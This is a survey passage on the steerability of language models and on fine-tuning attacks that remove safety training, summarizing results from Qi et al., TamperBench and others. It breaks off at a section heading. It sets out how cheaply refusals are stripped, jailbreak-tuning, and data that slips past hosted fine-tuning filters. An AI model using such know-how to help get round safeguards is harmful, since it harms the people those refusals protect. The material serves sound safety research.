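# Steerability of language models and their robustness to malicious fine-tuning

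## What steering and safety training do to a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its steerability is how easily and precisely people can move its behaviour towards a chosen target by rewording a request, intervening in the model's internal computation or training it further. Developers depend on steerability to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, but other people can use it too. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Malicious fine-tuning aims to remove a model's safety behaviour or make it more capable of harm, and a small amount often removes the refusals. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

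### From predicting text to refusing a request

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This objective does not specifically reward being helpful or avoiding harm. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in a way that resembles its training data.

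Suppose a user asks a base model how to get into a neighbour's email account. The model continues the question as if it were the opening of a document. It might produce a stranger's rebuke, working instructions, or more questions of the same kind, as on a forum's index page, because the web contains pages of all these kinds.

Post-training, a set of much smaller stages, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and then train it on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of two replies is better, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Some developers use another AI system as the judge, and some use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a reinforcement learning step. After these stages,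 the model treats the question about the email account as a request and replies with advice.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The preferred reply to the email question is now a refusal, perhaps with an offer to help the user recover their own account. Developers want the change to be narrow, because the model should still help someone who is locked out of their own email.

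*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts alignment and control at only the final 1% of training tokens, and describes the assistant as something developers construct on top of a base model that they optimised for a different objective. Earlier findings suggest that alignment training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text but leaves it in place, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took these findings as its starting point. If the knowledge of how to break into an account survives safety training in the same way, a little training in the opposite direction can make the model give the instructions again.

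### Three handles, and who can reach them

People steer a language model by prompting it, changing its activations or fine-tuning it. In prompting, the most familiar method, the user or the company running the service adds a description of the behaviour they want before the request.

Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Someone with access to them can change them while the model is running. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this using pairs of prompts, one ending in the target behaviour and the other in its opposite. The difference between the activations the two prompts produce, averaged over all the pairs, is called a steering vector. Adding this vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to the model's activations pushes the output towards the behaviour if λ is positive and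 away from it if λ is negative.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last through every later conversation. Most studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Access to the handles depends on how the developer releases the model.

| | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
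| User of a chat service | Yes | No | No |
| Customer of hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, through the provider | No |
| Holder of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer adapt a closed model through its provider's service without receiving the weights, and the provider can screen both the training data and the resulting model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that such screening partly worked on models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's checks disabled harmful versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after training, but the researchers also found ways to get GPT-4o past the checks. OpenAI did not evaluate the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which showed moderate amounts of harmful behaviour. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model without going through a provider, so no provider can screen the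 data or the result.

Researchers still disagree about which steering method works best. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on two small open-weight models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and both beat the existing activation methods. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many separate features, did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace much of that failure to the choice of features. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. Neither ranking transfers directly to attacks on safety training, because models aren't specifically trained to resist the benchmark's target concepts, which come from descriptions of autoencoder features.

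To measure steerability through prompts, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) compares a model's profile of answers with and without a steering prompt, and corrects for the model's starting point so that models can be compared. For activations, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* fits a straight line to the average strength of the target behaviour at each λ and takes the slope as the steerability. The slope measures the model's response to steering, not how strongly it already shows the behaviour unprompted.

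However, a slope simplifies how steering strength affects a model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, for every model and method tested, the rate of successful steering first rises with strength and then falls as more outputs overshoot. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) counts steering as successful only if the output expresses the target concept better while the model still follows instructions and writes fluently. The useful range of strengths also varies widely. With one method, it was over twenty times smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than on the two other models in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, and concepts such as emoji use or punctuation style were harder to steer than more abstract ones. A claim that one model is more steerable than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method, the strengths and the target behaviour.

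### Willingness and ability

What a model can produce differs from what a particular user can get out of it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, put this into a formula. Let r measure how well an output serves the user's goal. The user's shortfall, the distance between the best conceivable output and the one they actually obtain, splits into two parts:

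shortfall = (best conceivable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user obtains)

They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, they sampled an image from each of ten text-to-image models and asked people to reproduce it by prompting the same model, so the model was known to be able to produce the target. Annotators found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller study with language models had similar results.

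Refusal training can be read as an attempt to create a large steerability gap for harmful goals without changing anything else. The model can still produce the instructions for breaking into the email account, but it refuses users who ask for them. Bowen and colleagues express the same idea in terms of misuse, which requires a model to be both willing and capable. "Willing" here means only that the model complies with a request. Safety training mainly lowers willingness, while data filtering, which removes documents on chosen subjects from the pretraining text, aims to lower capability.

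The usual measure of harmful compliance is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It consists of 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit, and an automatic grader, itself a language model. The grader records whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1. The harmfulness score is

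score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Every refusal scores 0. An answer that rates 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness becomes 0.75 and 0.5 after rescaling, and scores 0.625. An answer that agrees cheerfully and then says nothing of use also scores 0.

The last case turned out to be common. Souly and colleagues studied jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get round a model's refusals, and compared graders with ratings by five people of 1,361 responses. A crude grader that only searched for the wording of a refusal overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.01. Follow-up experiments explained the discrepancy. The researchers ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge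 benchmark covering 57 subjects. There were no refusals to overcome in either set-up, so any drop in performance had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals elsewhere tended to lower performance most.

These models are now old, but the score is still used. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes it among the graders it compares, some of which return only a yes-or-no verdict. An "attack success rate" based on such verdicts is a different quantity from an average harmfulness score, even when both are given as percentages.

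A harmfulness score alone cannot establish that a model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose requests that moderately capable models can answer, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A low score is ambiguous too, since it can come from refusal or incompetence. Researchers therefore pair the score with a capability benchmark. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are benign, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answer letters, which gives a usable answer even when the most likely reply is a refusal. Answering multiple-choice questions falls short of being able to carry out an attack, but the benchmark measures knowledge independently of refusals.

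### Does better control make a model safer?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose take an optimistic view in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that developers can control AI because they can inspect and modify every weight, choose everything the model sees, and reset it after each experiment, none of which is possible with a human brain. If a model were secretly planning harm, they say, training would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and put it to better use. Each generation of controllable systems could then help control the next.

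That argument is about whether an AI system would escape its controllers. It is much less relevant to controllers with bad aims. Pope and Belrose count jailbreaks as a method of control, so in their view a successful jailbreak is no evidence that AI is hard to control. That is consistent, but it does not help a developer who wanted the model to refuse. Belrose has also said that the 1% figure excludes misuse. Byrnes's main objection is that an easy technical solution does not help if people decline to use it, and that some people will build dangerous systems on purpose. He grants that many of the essay's claims would be plausible for future systems whose training resembles that of today's language models.

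Li and colleagues propose a narrower, testable version of the optimistic view. They hypothesize that pretraining a model on more toxic text gives it a cleaner internal representation of toxicity, so developers can steer it away from toxic output with less damage to its other abilities. This better control in post-training would make the finished model less harmful.

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, start from almost the same picture of a model's internals but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that alignment training sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad behaviour, which lets a steering vector capture that distinction more accurately. An attacker then only needs to reverse the vector's sign to steer the model towards bad behaviour. They see a similar dilemma with jailbreaks, because theoretical work suggests that a long enough prompt can amplify any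 misaligned tendency left in a model, but training the model until none remains sharpens the distinction further. An attacker could also leave the model unchanged and use a second model to rewrite its answers to suit other values.

Steerability helps anyone who can change a model's weights, since a change has the same effect no matter who makes it. This is hard to deny, and it is enough to worry anyone releasing open weights. West and Aydin go further and suggest that better alignment may itself make a model easier to misalign. Their opinion article sketches examples but reports no measurements of its own, and testing the idea would require comparing models that differ in how well they are aligned. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) makes a related argument about prompting, which is that models are open to adversarial prompts because they learn so readily from instructions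 in the conversation, and that they could not lose this ability without losing much of their usefulness.

Castillo and colleagues accept that today's models are brittle but deny that steerability is to blame. They hold that robustness is a separate property, and that developers have to build it in early. Their diagnosis is that an ordinary model receives instructions and data through a single stream of text. Write f for the kind of text the model is dealing with, say an encyclopedia article or a forum thread. The model has to infer f from the context, so its prediction takes the form

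p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

with the sum running over the possible kinds. Whoever writes the context influences the last factor and can tip the model into a different mode. Castillo and colleagues supply f through a separate channel, which the model reads from the start of pretraining and which the text cannot overwrite. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or activation changes, and it held its course under adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a conventional model with a matching recipe and parameter count, which makes it harder to credit the result to some unrelated difference in training.

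If that holds up, a model can be easy to steer and still hard to hijack. But the adversary in these tests controlled only the model's inputs. The tests did not measure resistance to fine-tuning, which is a form of tamper resistance, meaning how much the model's weights or activations can be changed before a safeguard fails, provided the model stays useful. Castillo and colleagues have also released Mancelle-3B, so anyone can download the control channel along with the rest of the weights.

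## Fine-tuning tests on released models

Researchers began testing how well released models withstand fine-tuning in 2023, when Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. Each early study attacked one or two models, using its own data and graders. By 2026, researchers were comparing many models under the same attacks. Newer models have not changed the main finding that a small amount of training removes most refusals and leaves a model about as capable as before.

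### The first attacks

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and fine-tuned each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The training itself was ordinary. If θ stands for the weights of the released model, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that minimizes

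Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

with the sum running over the training examples. This is the pretraining objective again, restricted to the tokens of the answer. Nothing in it depends on what the answer is about.

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of its answers rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and 80.3% after fifty, and a hundred examples did not raise it further. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had generalized from a few examples to complying with prohibited requests they had not seen. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples in the safety training that this fine-tuning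 largely undid.

Two larger, more capable models resisted malicious fine-tuning no better than smaller ones. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked the largest Llama 2 model with LoRA on a single GPU. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, attacked GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

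| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm rating | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | Not given | Answers with the top harm rating | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Not published | Under $200 | Requests refused | 95% | 0.6% |
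| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | Requests answered harmfully | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The rows use different measures, so the four models can't be ranked from the table. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, which doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Zhan and colleagues also counted answers that complied but tried to talk the user out of the plan. Their starting figure of 6.8% was four of 59 requests, and three of those four were borderline, including one for an article promoting gambling.

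Both studies checked that the tuned models still worked. On MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, Llama 2 70B went from 62% to 63% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 81.3%. The GPT-4 result is more surprising because a weaker model wrote the training answers. GPT-4 learned to comply from those answers without dropping to the weaker model's level of ability. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 requests meant to be more complex or dangerous than the training data. The tuned GPT-4 answered ten at once and the other six after further conversation.

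The cost of removing safety training soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported doing this to Llama 3 for under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The work took minutes, compared with hundreds of GPU-hours for the same job in 2022. The added weights fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, so once one person has done the training, many others can download the result.

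### TamperBench

These studies do not show whether some models resist attacks better than others, because each used its own attack and measure. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each. The set includes base models, post-trained models and five versions of one Llama model with defences added by other researchers.

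The tests covered nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmless text to simulate accidental damage, one by updating all the weights and the other with LoRA. Three train it on harmful examples. One of these updates all the weights, one uses LoRA, and one uses translated examples to test whether damage done in one language spreads to others. Three more use jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply with it. The ninth alters the numerical representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

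An attack with badly chosen settings can fail and make a fragile model look robust. For each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials with different settings, and an automatic search chose each trial in the light of the earlier ones. They then kept the most harmful result, subject to a condition. Write S(c) for the StrongREJECT harmfulness score of the model that trial c produced, U(c) for its accuracy on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options), and U₀ for the accuracy before the attack. The reported score is

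score = max S(c), over trials c with U(c) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

In words, it is the most harmful version of the model that has lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90 and averages over the malicious attacks between 0.82 and 0.85. Preliminary runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores, and the added defences mostly failed.

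The choice of attack mattered little. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The remaining attacks on the weights averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Blocking the most damaging attack would therefore add almost no protection if the next one still worked.

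A high final score does not always mean that the attack had a large effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest in the set, but it had scored 0.64 before the attack. A lower score can also reflect weaker answers rather than more refusals. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

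The limit on lost capability keeps the search from selecting a badly damaged model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and picked the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning had cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, where guessing gives about 10%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but has lost too much capability to be useful to an attacker who wants working instructions. StrongREJECT only partly catches this problem, because an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong.

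The choice of limit is a judgement call. Loosening it from 10% to 20% raised the scores further, most visibly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so the apparent resistance of those two models depends partly on the limit. MMLU-Pro is also a stand-in for general ability, and a fairly good one. When a tampered model lost a tenth or more of its MMLU-Pro accuracy, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases. But scores on a benchmark of practical biology research skills did not move with MMLU-Pro at all, which matters because biology is one of the fields where people worry most about misuse.

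### Base and post-trained models

TamperBench also compared base models with post-trained versions of the same size. One would expect post-training to help, because a base model has had no safety training. In Qwen3 it did help slightly. In Llama 3 the post-trained models came out more harmful after the attacks than the base models did. The pattern held when Hossain and colleagues replaced their usual grader with a smaller one that runs locally, which gave these averages over the malicious attacks:

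| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The second grader is stricter. It scores the post-trained Llama 3 8B at 0.76, while the usual grader scores it at 0.85, so scores from different graders are not directly comparable.

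After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model. Its harmful answers were also slightly less specific (4.60 against 4.76) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65), on a scale from 1 to 5. Rescaled and put into the StrongREJECT formula, these averages give about 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model, matching the usual grader's scores. If the post-trained model had refused as rarely as the base model, it would have scored about 0.81, so its additional refusals account for rather more than half of the gap and its weaker answers for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions refused almost equally often and differed only in answer quality.

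After the fine-tuning attacks, the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained version wrote slightly more specific and convincing answers. The difference was larger at 1 billion parameters, where the post-trained model scored 4.71 for specificity and the base model scored 4.33. The post-trained model also refused less often at that size. Post-training had taught these models to answer questions well, and they kept that skill after the attacks even though they stopped refusing most requests.

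Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from several of the models before and after a LoRA attack. The Llama 3 base models mostly continued the user's request instead of answering it, and the 1-billion-parameter one answered only three of ten requests directly even after the attack. Before any tampering, the Qwen3-4B base model replied to five of the ten requests and refused four, much as an assistant would. This may explain why the families differ. If a base model already answers like an assistant, post-training adds less helpfulness, and refusals make up more of what it changes. But ten answers per model is a small sample, and Qwen's developers have not published the details of their safety training. Half of the post-trained Qwen3-4B's answers were also incoherent before the attack, so part of its apparent resistance may come from how the test ran the model.

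Neither effect is large enough for a developer to rely on. The two Qwen3-4B versions had worst-case scores of 0.85 and 0.89 with the usual grader.

### Benign fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune a model for purposes unrelated to its refusals, such as matching their company's style or handling legal documents. To test how such training affects safety, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the top harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Training Llama 2 to handle images raised the share from 0% to 18.8%. After fine-tuning, both models answered harmful requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political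 campaigning more often than other harmful requests.

TamperBench found the same gap between accidental and deliberate harm in newer models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after training on harmless book text and 0.85 after the malicious attacks. The 0.35 overstates the harm from a typical accident, because the search picked the most harmful of 40 trials, while a developer acting in good faith runs one or two and does not choose the worst.

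Fine-tuning on some ordinary datasets hardly weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, stopping each run at the same training loss, then attacked each resulting model with three automated jailbreak methods. On average, 18.8% of attacks succeeded against the original model. The rate was 20.4% after training on Alpaca, 20.0% after electrical engineering questions, and 21.7% after either legal or cybersecurity questions. Two harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. General ability barely changed in any of the runs. The reported rates move in steps of about 1.25 points, which suggests 80 test requests. If so, the increases for ordinary data amount to no more than four extra answers per attack.

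Pandey and colleagues then tested which features of a dataset correlate with lost safety. Attack success was higher when answers were longer and when prompts and answers were more toxic, with rank correlations of about 0.7 for each. It was lower when prompts were more positive in tone and answers used a more varied vocabulary. Similarity in meaning between prompts and answers made no difference. They also estimated that toxic prompts reduce safety almost entirely by shifting the model's internal representations during training. However, the analysis covered only six datasets, two of them harmful by design, so the correlations may largely reflect the difference between harmful and ordinary data.

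He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for individual harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model, either in their representations or in the direction in which they push the weights. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on the selected examples degraded safety. Many of them contained lists, bullet points or mathematics, so the features that matter need not relate to the subject. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites another possible factor from the literature, how closely the new data resemble the original safety training data.

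Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the effect of the data from the effect of training itself. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by the model being trained, Llama-3.2-1B. Training on its own answers reduced the model's safety far less than training on the original ones, and a single pass over the Dolly version even improved it slightly. The procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the damage must come from content or format in the original answers that was new to the model.

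Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether these losses can be measured reliably. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Safety fell in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random, the answers also varied from one test to the next, more so for tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

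A spread of nine points is several times larger than the differences between ordinary datasets that Pandey and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures, but it is a good reason not to read much into the order of those datasets. Results differ even more between studies. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average harm rating from 1.29 to 2.47 on Qi and colleagues' five-point scale, while *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that harmless datasets raised GPT-4's rating from 1.07 to 4.6 on a similar scale. It is well established that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but how much it will do so in a particular case is nearly impossible to predict without testing the finished model, preferably more than once.

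### Hosted fine-tuning

In 2023 OpenAI's checks on customers' training data caught some harmful examples and missed others. The filter let through all 100 of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples, although GPT-4 gave each one the highest harm rating when used as a judge. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports that the filter blocked harmful datasets for GPT-4 but accepted harmless ones that weakened the model's safeguards. OpenAI tightened its filter after Zhan and colleagues reported their attack, but their training examples still got through. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that screening examples one at a time has basic limits, because data that look harmless can still introduce harmful behaviour.

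A provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the top harm rating was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. This was still more than ten times the 1.8% rate before fine-tuning.

Checks on the finished model seem to have made more difference. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service in 2025, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, whereas the open-weight models they trained fulfilled more. The job log listed an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies, which took about 13 minutes and had to finish before the model became available. The log has no information on why the model became safer, and Fraser and colleagues suspect a further safety measure during training or use. However, when the tuned model did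 answer hate-speech requests, it sometimes produced threats and insults that the original had not.

OpenAI was still running a check of this kind in May 2026, when a customer complained on its developer forum that an evaluation called "refusals_v3" kept failing with internal errors on jobs for GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, new users can no longer join, existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months, and tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) gives 6 January 2027 as the end of the retraining period. The models OpenAI was due to retire in October included versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with all customer fine-tuned versions of them.

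Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning, increasingly on models that anyone can download. Microsoft's options include Llama 3.3 70B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Screening on such a service can catch careless customers, but a determined attacker can avoid it by downloading the same weights.

### Compliance and harm

All of these tests grade a model's replies to questions and do not measure whether those replies lead to injuries or crimes. When Fraser and colleagues asked their tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner, the Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy and the Mistral model produced a stream of abuse, but the grader counted both requests as fulfilled. StrongREJECT's specificity rating would separate these two replies, but its grader does not check whether instructions work. Different safety measures also give partly different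 results. Across the tampered models in TamperBench, changes in the StrongREJECT score had rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety benchmarks.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tests models' knowledge instead of their compliance. It followed 11 models through a whole run of malicious fine-tuning and, at regular intervals, multiplied their error rate on questions about hazardous biology, which it treats as safety, by their accuracy on general benchmarks. Integrating this product over the run rewards a model for resisting longer before it fails, which TamperBench's worst-case score does not. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B with 0.316, and the number of parameters did not predict the order. But the product doesn't adjust for a model's starting knowledge, so an ordinary model that knows a lot of biology gets a poor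 safety figure before the attack begins, however well its refusals would have survived.

The harm a tampered model can do also depends on its capability. The models in the main TamperBench comparison have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models of 2026, and a small model that complies with every request may still offer little that a search engine does not. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues likewise judged that Llama 2 had limited scope for misuse, and they expected later models to be more dangerous. To measure how much a tampered model adds, researchers would have to compare what people can accomplish with and without it on realistic tasks.

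The scores may also understate the danger. TamperBench allowed each fine-tuning attack 40 trials and a fixed amount of data, and an attacker with more of either could do better. Low scores are therefore less reassuring than high scores are concerning, because a single successful trial shows that a safeguard can fail, and 40 unsuccessful ones don't rule that out.

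## Studies of where refusals sit inside a model

A little fine-tuning removes refusals with almost no loss of ability, so refusing must depend on something that training can change without disturbing the rest of the model. Researchers have looked for it by comparing the text and activations that models produce before and after safety training.

### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and had both versions of each model predict the answers token by token. At position k, they measured the distance between the two predictions as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

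D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, given the request and the answer so far. D(k) is zero where the two models make the same predictions. D(k) was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

Shallow training can still produce a model that looks safe. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product,

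p(h | x) = p(first token of h | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token of h)

and training can bring it close to zero by lowering only the first factor. Asked how to get into a neighbour's email account, such a model almost always opens with "I cannot". But its predictions for the later part of a helpful answer are nearly those of the base model.

The opening words of an answer have a large effect even without safety training. The Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining that a text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. A harmful opening has the opposite effect. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

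Malicious fine-tuning acts most strongly on the same few opening tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 attacks, the gradients, which determine how much the weights change, were by far the largest at the start of the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values, the share reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that much of the effect comes from changes to the predictions for the opening tokens, although an attacker who has the weights can omit the penalty.

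Safety training uses refusals hundreds of tokens long, but its effect is concentrated in the opening tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that this happens because the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove a version of this. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With ε that large, the bound rules nothing out, so the theorem supports the intuition but doesn't exactly explain how real models behave. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens form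 part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive training signal from many positions at once.

Later work supports the finding that refusals are shallow, but shows that this results from how developers usually train them and that other training can reach further into the answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how far safety training shifts their probability on harmful questions, and treats the top 50 as the ones that carry safety behaviour. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout the response on safety questions, but only a little on general questions.

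A model's activations also carry information about harm well past the start of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmfulness becomes easier to detect in the activations as a harmful answer gets longer, if they are read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The tokens of the answer itself give a much weaker signal. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer while its activations still indicate that the answer is harmful.

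### One direction, or several

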